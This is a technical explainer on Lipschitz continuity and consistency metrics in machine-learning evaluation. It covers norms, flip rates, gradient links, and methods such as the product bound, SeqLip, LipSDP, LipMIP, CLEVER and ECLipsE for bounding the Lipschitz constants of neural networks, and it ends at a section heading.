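# Lipschitz continuity and consistency metrics in machine-learning evaluation

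## What the two terms mean

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number K such that moving the input by any distance d moves the output by at most K times d. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. A consistency metric measures how often a machine-learning model's answer stays the same when testers alter an input in ways that should not change the correct answer. Both numbers describe how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input, but they can still lead to very different conclusions about the same model, mostly because of how they are defined.

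Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor of mathematics at Bonn, wrote down the inequality in 1864 in a study of Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues on neural networks with known Lipschitz constants. He later used it to show when a differential equation has exactly one solution. It entered neural network research through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, one of the two groups that first described the effect, treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much each operation could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were very large.

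### Scores, labels and distances

A classifier assigns an input to a class in two steps. First, a score function gives each class a real-valued score, called a logit. Then the classifier picks the class with the highest score as the predicted label. If a photograph scores 7.1 for "cat", 6.8 for "dog" and 1.2 for "lorry", the label is "cat". The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, here 0.3. With only two classes, the difference between the two scores is enough, because its sign determines the label.

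Calling a change small requires a measure of distance. An input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the difference between two inputs is another list of the same length. A norm turns that list into a single number, its size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list. For example, brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image (784 pixels) by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.84 in ℓ1. Brightening only one pixel, by 0.28, gives the same ℓ2 size but raises the ℓ∞ size from 0.01 to 0.28.

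A perturbation set is the collection of altered versions of an input that the tester assumes have the same correct answer as the original. It can be a ball, which contains every image within some distance of the original, or a finite list, such as tilted, brightened or blurred versions of a photograph. For a language model, the list can be a paraphrase set, which contains differently worded questions with the same meaning. A consistency metric requires only the perturbation set, but a Lipschitz constant also requires a distance between inputs, and it is not obvious how to define that distance for two wordings of a question.

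### The Lipschitz constant

Written out, a function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs of different inputs. (Strictly, it is the supremum, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, because sometimes no pair attains it.) Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, allow the numerator and denominator to use different norms. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, do the same and give the constant a subscript p→q, where p is the input norm and q is the output norm. They remark that mathematicians do not normally use this version, though it is useful for proving that a prediction cannot change.

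A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in its input. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixels of the image above has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ1, 28 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ∞. A Lipschitz constant is therefore hard to interpret without its norm.

The function 2x − 1 has Lipschitz constant 2, since the ratio of output change to input change is exactly 2 for every pair of points. The absolute value |x| has constant 1 despite the corner at zero. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because x² − y² equals (x + y)(x − y), so the ratio is |x + y|, which grows without limit as the points move outwards. On the interval from −3 to 3, the ratio never exceeds 6. Continuity requires small input changes to produce small output changes, and Lipschitz continuity also limits the output change to a fixed multiple of the input change.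 The function √x on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous but not Lipschitz, because the ratio between a small x and 0 is √x / x = 1/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

Mathematicians distinguish between global and local constants because of functions like x². A global constant covers every pair of inputs in the function's domain, while a local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs inside a stated region. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) uses a small ball around one data point as the region of interest for certifying robustness. A function is called "locally Lipschitz" if every point has some neighbourhood with a finite constant, so x² is locally Lipschitz but √x on [0, 1] is not.

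The word "local" has a second use. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one nominal input and compares every other point in the region only with that input, which can give a smaller number than comparing all pairs. For x² on the region between 0 and 2, the ratio approaches 4 over all pairs but only 3 when measured from the centre at 1. The second figure is enough to tell whether the output can move far from its value at one image, but comparing "local constants" from different papers without checking which definition each uses would be a mistake.

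*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) proves that on a compact convex domain (closed, bounded, and containing the straight line between any two of its points) the global constant equals the largest of the local ones. The argument divides the straight line between two inputs into short steps. The rate of change on each step is at most the largest local constant, so the rate over the whole line is too. The largest must be taken over every point of the domain, so an evaluator who measures local constants at ten thousand test images and reports the highest has found only a lower bound on the global constant.

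### The link to gradients

The local rate of change of a smooth function is its gradient, the list of slopes in each input direction. Latorre and colleagues state that if a real-valued function is differentiable and Lipschitz continuous on an open convex set, its Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of its gradient on that set. The dual norm of a gradient is the greatest rise that a step of size 1 can produce. It is the gradient's ℓ2 length when steps are measured in ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute slopes when they are measured in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm lets every coordinate move by the full step size at once, which is why the pixel-adding function reached 784.

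One half of the proof uses the mean value theorem. The difference between two outputs equals the dot product of the displacement between the inputs and the gradient at some point on the line between them, so the steepest gradient bounds the ratio of output difference to input distance. The domain must be convex so that this line stays inside it. For example, a function defined only on two separate intervals, with value 0 between 0 and 1 and value 1 between 1.1 and 2, has zero slope throughout both intervals. But its Lipschitz constant is 10, because two points on either side of the gap can be as little as 0.1 apart while their outputs differ by 1.

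Many neural networks are not smooth because they use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and has no derivative at zero. Jordan and Dimakis extend the theorem to such networks, and to networks with several outputs, by replacing the gradient at a kink with all the averages of the slopes found just around it. They also show that standard software can compute the wrong slope. For example, the expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0 and so returns a slope of 2 there. Using the steepest computed gradient as the Lipschitz constant would then give twice the true value. They prove that this failure can affect only a vanishingly small set of networks.

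### The general form of a consistency metric

Nearly all consistency metrics follow the same procedure, though their formulas differ. The tester chooses a set of inputs, builds a perturbation set for each, runs the model on all of them, compares the outputs, and combines the comparisons into one number. For example, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines "perturbation robustness" for images as the probability that the model gives a perturbed image the same label as the original, averaged over the kinds of perturbation and over the images.

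One minus that probability is a flip rate, the share of perturbed inputs whose predicted label differs from the label of the reference input. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this share the "Flip Probability" when the perturbation is random noise. They use "Flip Rate" for the same share divided by that of AlexNet, an older image network they use as a baseline. A flip rate of 0.8 in their sense means 80 percent as many flips as AlexNet, which could be few or many.

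The comparison step can check the model's answer for the altered image against either its earlier answer or the true label. The same paper uses the true label in its definition of "corruption robustness". Only the perturbation version, which uses the earlier answer, is a consistency metric in the strict sense, and it gives a perfect score to a model that answers "cat" to every image. That model's score function could also have a Lipschitz constant of 0. Brau and colleagues similarly note that a mathematical guarantee that a prediction is stable does not prove that it is correct, and that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can be provably wrong about everything near it.

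### Worst case and average

The last step, combining the comparisons, matters just as much. A tester can average over all perturbed inputs or count an input as failed if any single perturbation flips the model's output. The average estimates how often the output flips under the chosen perturbations. The worst-case count cannot fall as the tester adds perturbations, whereas the average can rise or fall. Two worst-case figures are therefore hard to compare unless both testers tried the same perturbations.

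*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) relates average-case and adversarial robustness through p, the probability that random noise leaves an input's predicted class unchanged. Average-case robustness is p itself. Adversarial robustness concerns only whether p is less than 1, because then some perturbation changes the class. This criterion makes sense for noise that stays within a fixed distance of the input. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so under it p is below 1 for practically any classifier that uses more than one label. The simplest way to estimate p is to draw many noisy copies of the input and count how many keep the predicted class. This count is weak evidence about the worst case, because if one noisy copy in 10,000 flips the label, a test with 1,000 copies will find no flips about nine times in ten.

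Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations for real networks take little computation to find deliberately but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), which makes recommendations to the US Department of Defense, calls for evaluators to report performance under both average and worst-case perturbations. It encourages worst-case testing even where nobody expects an attacker, because such testing may expose weaknesses that random noise would miss.

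A Lipschitz constant measures the worst case because it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For example, a score might stay at 0 up to an input of 0.500, rise steadily to 1 at 0.501, and stay there. Its constant is 1,000, although it is flat across 99.9 percent of the interval from 0 to 1. An average over random inputs would barely reflect the rise.

### Why a label has no Lipschitz constant

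The Lipschitz constant discussed so far describes the score function. The label generally has no such constant. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must switch somewhere, and points on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, the output changes by 1 over an arbitrarily small change in input, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the simplest case, a classifier that divides space in two halfway between two training points. This classifier has no Lipschitz constant because its slope at the boundary is what the paper calls "infinite", but its label is stable around each training point, up to half the distance between them.

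Brau and colleagues state as a general rule that no classifier can be Lipschitz unless it gives every input the same label. They argue that Lipschitz functions are continuous, while labels jump from one value to another. The rule holds on a connected domain, meaning one without gaps, such as the space of all possible lists of pixel values. It can fail on a domain with gaps. The earlier function on two separate intervals takes only the values 0 and 1, is not constant, and has a Lipschitz constant of 10.

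The exception is of some practical interest because real data may well have gaps. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined four image datasets and found that the distances between images of different classes were much larger than the perturbations typically used in attacks. The paper shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for data with such a separation r, and constructs one by rounding the output of a locally Lipschitz function with constant 1/r to a label. The useful Lipschitz constant is still that of the function before rounding.

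When people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its score function is Lipschitz. Most consistency metrics use the predicted label instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against comparing predicted probabilities because networks differ in calibration, which is how well their confidence matches how often they are right. Scores are therefore not comparable across networks in the way that labels are.

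### An example in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number x, the score is 2x − 1, and the label is positive when the score is above 0 and negative when it is below. The label switches at x = 0.5. We shift each of the inputs 0.1, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.9 down and up by 0.06.

| Input | Score | Score after −0.06 | Score after +0.06 | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.92 | −0.68 | 0 |
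| 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.22 | +0.02 | 1 |
| 0.52 | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.16 | 1 |
| 0.90 | +0.80 | +0.68 | +0.92 | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant is 2, and every shift of 0.06 moves the score by exactly 0.12. Two of the eight shifted inputs change label, so the flip rate is 25 percent. In the same eight runs of the model, two of the four original inputs change label at least once, so the worst-case figure is 50 percent.

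Multiplying the score by 10 raises the constant from 2 to 20. No score changes sign, so every label stays the same and the flip counts are still 2 of 8 and 2 of 4. The constant can also be lowered without changing any labels. The sigmoid function maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/4, as Luo and colleagues show in correcting an earlier paper that had given 1. Passing the original score through the sigmoid lowers the constant to 1/2, and moving the threshold from 0 to 1/2 keeps every label the same. The three models give identical labels but have constants of 20, 2 and 1/2, so the constant alone does not rank models by how stable their answers are. It is informative when compared with the size of the scores. At input 0.52, dividing the original score of 0.04 by the constant 2 gives 0.02, which is the distance to the switch at 0.5, and the tenfold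 score gives the same result. A certified radius, a distance within which the label provably cannot change, is based on this division.

The flip rate has the opposite weakness because it depends on the test as well as the model. Replacing 0.45 and 0.52 with 0.2 and 0.8 reduces it to zero, as does shifting the original four inputs by 0.01, although the model and its constant of 2 stay the same. A flip rate without a description of the inputs and perturbations is therefore about as uninformative as a Lipschitz constant without its norm.

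### Other meanings of "consistency"

"Consistency" has several other technical uses, even within research on language models. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. What they call semantic consistency is closest to a consistency metric. It requires that f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same. They also separate tests that vary the input from tests that repeat the same input and compare the answers. Repeating an input reveals the randomness in how a model chooses its words, and they warn that setting this randomness high can make a model look less consistent than it is. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) switched the randomness off for this reason, so that any difference between answers had to come from the wording.

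The remaining senses are different properties altogether:

- Statistical consistency belongs to an estimator, a rule for computing an unknown quantity from data. The estimator is consistent if its results converge in probability on the true value as the amount of data grows. Nobody perturbs anything.
- Self-consistency decoding is a way of producing an answer. The model works through the same question several times, and the most common final answer wins. Some authors use "self-consistency" for something else again, namely whether a model's explanations stay stable across similar inputs.
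- Factual consistency usually means agreement with a source, for instance that a summary adds nothing that contradicts the document. Novikova and colleagues complain that papers often leave the definition vague and let human annotators decide. The usage is also drifting: *Hallucination-R1* (2026) has "factual consistency" in its title and studies models that answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase of it, which is a consistency metric's business.
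- Logical consistency means freedom from contradiction between answers to different questions. A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation, and one that accepts "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" should accept "X implies Z". Here the right answers are supposed to differ in a prescribed way, so counting how often the answer stays the same would measure the wrong thing.

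## Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network

A feedforward neural network applies one simple function after another. The Lipschitz constant of each function is easy to find, but the constant of the whole network is not. Multiplying the constants of the individual functions gives an upper bound, but it is often far too large, and much of the work on this problem is on finding tighter bounds that are still guaranteed to hold.

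### Multiplying through the layers

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant K_f and g has constant K_g. Applying g after f to two inputs x and y gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ K_g · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_g · K_f · ‖x − y‖,

so the combined function has a constant of at most K_g · K_f.

A typical layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of fixed offsets called biases, and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. The biases cancel when one value of Wx + b is subtracted from another, so the Lipschitz constant of this linear part in Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The same rule covers convolutional layers, which are also linear. If the activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the spectral norms, ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖, which is called the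 product bound.

Most activation functions act on one number at a time, and their Lipschitz constant is their steepest slope. Softmax is an exception, because it turns a whole list of scores into probabilities. Luo and colleagues give these constants for Euclidean distance:

| Activation function | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, ELU (usual settings) | 1 |
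| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| Swish | about 1.1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) gives a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid. This value still produces a valid upper bound, but each sigmoid layer makes the bound four times larger than necessary. Using 1 for GELU may not produce a valid upper bound. In a network with twelve GELU layers, the result could be too low by a factor of 1.13¹², or about 4.3.

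Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + φ(x), where x is the block's input and φ is its inner function. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, and x alone has constant 1, so a block has a constant of at most 1 + K if φ has constant K. Twelve such blocks in sequence with K = 1 have a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. The true constant can be much smaller, because φ may counteract a change in the input. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input and has constant 1/2, but the rule gives a bound of 3/2.

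Luo and colleagues extend this rule to any network without loops. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output, then add the products. Multiplying block by block gives the same number if the bound for each block is itself a sum over paths, although they describe it as much tighter. The self-attention layers of language models need separate treatment because they have no global Lipschitz constant.

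### A network with two hidden neurons

A small example shows how far the product bound can be from the truth. Take the network

f(x) = w · ReLU(Wx), with W = diag(3, 1) and w = (1, 2),

which works out as f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁) + 2 · ReLU(x₂). The matrix W stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 3. The spectral norm of w is its length, √5. The product bound is 3√5, or about 6.71.

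The exact constant is the length of the longest gradient. The slope in x₁ is 3 when x₁ is positive and 0 when it is negative, and the slope in x₂ is likewise 2 or 0. The four possible gradients are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2), and the longest has length √13, or about 3.61. Near the point (−1, 1), the first neuron is off and the second is on, so the gradient is (0, 2) and the local constant is 2 for any ball around the point with a radius of up to 1. A larger ball includes points where both inputs are positive, so its local constant is √13.

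The product bound is almost twice the exact constant because it multiplies the largest possible stretch from each layer, and no single change in the input gets both. Here W stretches most along the first coordinate, while w responds more strongly to the second. Scaman and Virmaux describe the same effect in deep networks, where the product bound is exact only if each activation layer carries the most-stretched direction of one matrix into the most-stretched direction of the next. They calculate that if these directions were random, and each matrix had one dominant direction, every activation layer would lower the constant by a factor of about π. With five linear layers, the product bound would then be about 100 times too large.

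The product bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. ReLU(ax) equals a · ReLU(x) for any positive a, so multiplying the weights going into a neuron by 1,000 and dividing the weights coming out by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to the first neuron above raises the product bound from 6.71 to about 6,000. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. Rescaling can also lower the bound. Dividing the first row of W by 3 and multiplying the first entry of w by 3 gives a matrix with spectral norm 1 and an output row (3, 2), so the product bound drops to √13, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

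### Why exact computation is hard

The example required checking only four gradients. In a larger ReLU network, each hidden neuron is also either on or off for a given input, and the pattern determines the gradient. Twenty neurons have about a million possible patterns, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Some patterns may not occur for any input, so trying them all also requires checking which ones do.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers. An algorithm that could do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

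The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding, for given vectors h₁, …, hₙ, a list σ of numbers between 0 and 1 that maximizes the sum of the squares (hᵢ · σ)². The proof uses a network whose first weight matrix has these vectors as its columns and whose output is the sum of the hidden neurons. If σ records which neurons are on, the slope of the output in the i-th input is hᵢ · σ, so the squared length of the gradient equals the sum in the original problem. That sum is largest when every entry of σ is 0 or 1, which matches neurons that are off or on, and the construction ensures that every such pattern occurs for some input. Finding the Lipschitz constant of this network therefore solves the original problem.

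This worst-case result does not rule out exact answers for small networks or good bounds for particular large ones. However, Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating the constant well is hard in general.

### Upper bounds

The product bound requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix, usually computed by power iteration. The algorithm starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. For the matrix diag(3, 1) and the starting vector (1, 1), the estimate is 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so an evaluator who stops early may get a product slightly below the true product bound, which is then not strictly guaranteed to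 be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

The full matrix of a convolutional layer can be too large to write down. Scaman and Virmaux instead run power iteration using the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖², which standard automatic differentiation software computes with one forward and one backward pass through the layer. Their AutoLip algorithm applies the composition rule to any program that such software can differentiate. For a plain chain of layers, it returns the product bound.

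SeqLip corrects for some of the misalignment between layers. It factors each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, then regroups the factors so that each group contains a single activation layer. For each group, it searches for the on-off pattern that gives the largest spectral norm, then multiplies these norms together. Because it searches each layer separately, a network with four activation layers of 20 neurons each takes about four million trials, whereas a joint search would take 2⁸⁰. Wider layers require a greedy search, which can miss the best pattern, and the result may then no longer be an upper bound.

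To test these bounds, Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with only two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With two inputs, they could compute the gradient on a fine grid and get close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gradient on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

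The product bound is about five times the grid value at four layers and more than 1,100 times at ten. SeqLip is closer, but at ten layers it is still about 144 times the grid value. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound was 36 million and the greedy version of SeqLip gave 5.45 million.

The true Lipschitz constant may grow far more slowly with depth than the product of the layers' spectral norms. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) study wide networks with random weights and no biases, which roughly describes a network before training. With d inputs and L hidden layers, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is very likely to be within a fixed factor of √(d · ln(eL)). Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by about 1.8, but it multiplies the product bound by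 roughly 11,600 because each added matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83. The theorem requires networks much wider than they are deep and does not cover trained networks.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses convex optimisation to compute guaranteed upper bounds, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU's output never changes by more than its input. LipSDP also uses the fact that ReLU never decreases, so its slope between any two points is between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues show why this matters with the difference of two neurons, σ(3x) − σ(2x). If the slope of σ could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the constant could be as high as 5. If the slope is between 0 and 1, the constant is at most 3. For ReLU the true value is 1, because the difference is 0 when x is negative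 and x when x is positive.

LipSDP uses the weight matrices and the slope limits to form one inequality for each neuron. It then searches for non-negative multipliers such that the weighted sum of these inequalities implies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ with K as small as possible. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, express this condition as a requirement that a single large matrix have only positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest K is then a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The resulting K is a certified upper bound on the global Euclidean constant.

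LipSDP has several versions. LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each neuron and gives the exact constant, √13, on the two-neuron network above. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which leaves fewer unknowns to solve for, and gives about 4.96. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, but Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021, so the value LipSDP-Network gives is not a certified bound.

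The main drawback of LipSDP is the amount of computation it needs, since its matrix covers every neuron at once. Xu and Sivaranjani describe this computation as exponential in the number of layers, while Dirksen and colleagues describe the method as polynomial-time. Polynomial time is the standard description for semidefinite programs, but a running time that grows as a high-degree polynomial is still too slow for large networks.

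The product bound, SeqLip and LipSDP are also limited because they do not use the biases. Kuang and colleagues give a network with one input in which every neuron has input weight 1 and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. With 100 neurons and equal biases, the neurons cancel in pairs, so the output never changes and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, the constant is 50. The weights are the same in both cases, so any valid bound that depends only on the weights must be at least 50 for both, and the product bound is 100.

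### Exact values on a bounded region

LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm, uses the network's biases. It takes a ReLU network and a bounded region of inputs, such as a box around one image. It first computes a range for the value entering each neuron, which shows that some neurons are always on or always off within the region. It assigns each remaining neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. It then writes the network and its gradient as linear constraints on these variables and uses a mixed-integer programming solver to find the largest gradient norm. The solver splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose best possible value is below one it has already found.

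If the solver finishes, it returns the exact local constant. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, so the method suits small networks or small regions. An evaluator who stops the solver early still gets a valid upper bound from the remaining cases.

LipMIP measures input changes in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm because these keep the problem linear. On a box around the origin, it would give 3 or 5 for the two-neuron network, depending on the norm, and neither is comparable with the Euclidean value of √13. Kuang and colleagues list several other exact methods, including quadratic versions of the same idea and branch-and-bound searches, all of which take exponential time in the worst case.

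### Lower bounds and estimates

The length of the gradient at any point is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, except at the rare points where the software returns a wrong gradient. The simplest approach is to compute the gradient at many points and keep the longest, which takes one backward pass per point for a network with a single output. For a smooth network, an optimiser can also move a point towards steeper regions. Scaman and Virmaux note that this fails for ReLU networks, because their gradient is constant within each linear region and the optimiser has no slope to follow.

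Random sampling works well for the two-neuron network. A quarter of the points near the origin have both neurons on, so sampling ten random points finds √13 about 94 percent of the time. Sampling works badly with many inputs. If the network had 30 neurons, each attached to its own input, only about one point in a billion would have them all on. The gap between the bounds can be enormous. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on images of handwritten digits, the best lower bound Scaman and Virmaux found was 108, while greedy SeqLip gave 820,000. They suspect 108 is too low, because the same search method had missed the true value on their smaller networks.

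CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), estimates the true maximum gradient length because the largest sampled value can be too low. The method draws many batches of random points from a ball around one input, computes the gradient of the difference between two class scores at each point, and records the length of the longest gradient in each batch. Extreme value theory predicts that the maximum of a large random sample follows a reverse Weibull distribution when the sampled quantity has a finite upper limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to the batch maxima and uses its upper limit as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the difference between the scores by this estimate gives the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far the input must move before the label changes.

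CLEVER requires only backward passes for the samples, so it can handle networks that are much too large for LipSDP or LipMIP. But its output is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true constant.

Ian Goodfellow's *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) argues that CLEVER can make a network look more robust than it is. Researchers had mostly measured robustness by attacking a network, which overestimates robustness when the attack is weak. CLEVER was meant to avoid this by estimating a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. However, the estimate is too high under gradient masking, where a network has tiny gradients at most points but its output still changes sharply elsewhere. For example, suppose a network first rounds every pixel value. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of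 zero and the network appears infinitely robust, even though its label can change whenever a pixel crosses a rounding threshold.

Weng and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They proposed running the network as usual but replacing the masking step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Rounding, for instance, can be treated as if it left the pixel unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier. The reply covers only cases where the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient, so it does not answer the general objection. A continuous function can cause the same problem as the rounding network, which arguably falls outside the theory behind CLEVER because its output jumps and it therefore has no Lipschitz constant. The score described earlier that rises from 0 to 1 between inputs of 0.500 and 0.501 has a constant of 1,000, but 500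 random points between 0 and 1 miss the rise about six times in ten. All the sampled gradients are then zero, and no distribution fitted to them can recover the constant.

### Faster certified bounds

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed for certified bounds. In 2024, Xu and Sivaranjani published ECLipsE, which breaks the large matrix in LipSDP into a sequence of small problems, one for each layer. Kuang and colleagues explain it as choosing a new way to measure distance at each layer, so that the distance between two signals never grows as they pass through the network. Comparing the last of these distances with the distance between the outputs gives the Lipschitz bound. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. Because ECLipsE chooses its multipliers one layer at a time, its bound is never tighter than LipSDP-Neuron's and can be looser.

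ECLipsE-Gen-Local, from 2025, extends the method to local constants, which apply within a ball around one input. For each layer in turn, it runs the centre of the ball through the network and bounds how far the value entering each neuron can move from its value at the centre. Within these bounds, the slope of the activation function may vary much less than it does overall. If the value entering a tanh neuron stays between 2 and 3, for example, the slope is between 0.01 and 0.07, whereas the global limits are 0 and 1. The algorithm uses these narrower limits in the small problem for that layer.

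In the two-neuron network, for example, consider a ball of radius 0.5 around (−1, 1). Inside it, the first neuron's input is between −4.5 and −1.5, so that neuron is always off, and the second neuron's input is between 0.5 and 1.5, so that neuron is always on. The network is therefore linear inside the ball, and the bound becomes 2, which is exact. For tanh neurons, the formula that Xu and Sivaranjani give for the largest slope is correct only if the input range excludes zero, where the slope reaches 1.

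The most accurate version of the algorithm solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, with one multiplier per neuron. A faster version uses one multiplier per layer, and a third replaces the programs with closed-form formulas. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite methods and give significantly tighter bounds than global approaches. For very small balls, the bound approaches the length of the gradient at the centre. This is a useful check, but such balls are the easiest case because few neurons can switch on or off inside them.

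Kuang and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of semidefinite programming comes from rescaling the weights, which reduced 6.71 to √13 in the example. They trained a three-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons per hidden layer on handwritten digits and computed three upper bounds on its Lipschitz constant.

| Method | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound after optimal rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
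| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieves 54 percent of the improvement in about a ninth of the time. The remaining gap reportedly nearly disappears for some other networks, such as those trained with adaptive optimisers. The times are only a rough guide because they come from one small network and the paper's own implementation of ECLipsE. The true constant is unknown, so even the best of the three bounds could be well above it. The paper mainly proposes keeping the product bound and training networks for which it is tight.

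### Testing the methods on known constants

Papers on this subject usually compare upper bounds and treat the lowest as the best. This shows which bound is tightest, but not how close any of them is to the true Lipschitz constant. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, instead built ReLU networks whose constant they knew in advance.

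They chose random weight matrices with spectral norm 1 and aligned them so that the most-stretched direction coming out of one layer was the most-stretched direction going into the next. They made every entry of these directions nonnegative so that ReLU would leave them unchanged. An input along the first of these directions passes through the network without shrinking, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 1. The product bound is also 1, so the constant is exactly 1.

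They ran four methods on networks of different widths and depths. LipSDP gave values close to 1 but could only handle a small range of network sizes. They used LipSDP-Network, the version with the counterexample, so its accuracy here does not make it a certified bound in general. SeqLip was also accurate when a genetic algorithm searched for the on-off patterns, but rarely when the search was greedy. Scaman and Virmaux had found that their own greedy search came within 1 percent of the best pattern whenever they could check, so the difference may come from the implementation or the size of the networks. The fourth method, random sampling, became less accurate as the number of inputs grew, but depth did not affect it.

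These networks are unusually easy because the product bound, normally the loosest method, is exact on all of them, and finding the constant only requires finding the direction that the first matrix stretches most. Piat and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the test as a measure of general accuracy. They argue that it is more useful for detecting failures, since a method that gets these networks wrong is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones. They also tried to train more general networks to have a chosen constant, and the results roughly followed the targets. But the procedure does not guarantee that a network has the chosen constant, so they did not use those networks to judge the estimators.

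## How a Lipschitz constant guarantees a prediction

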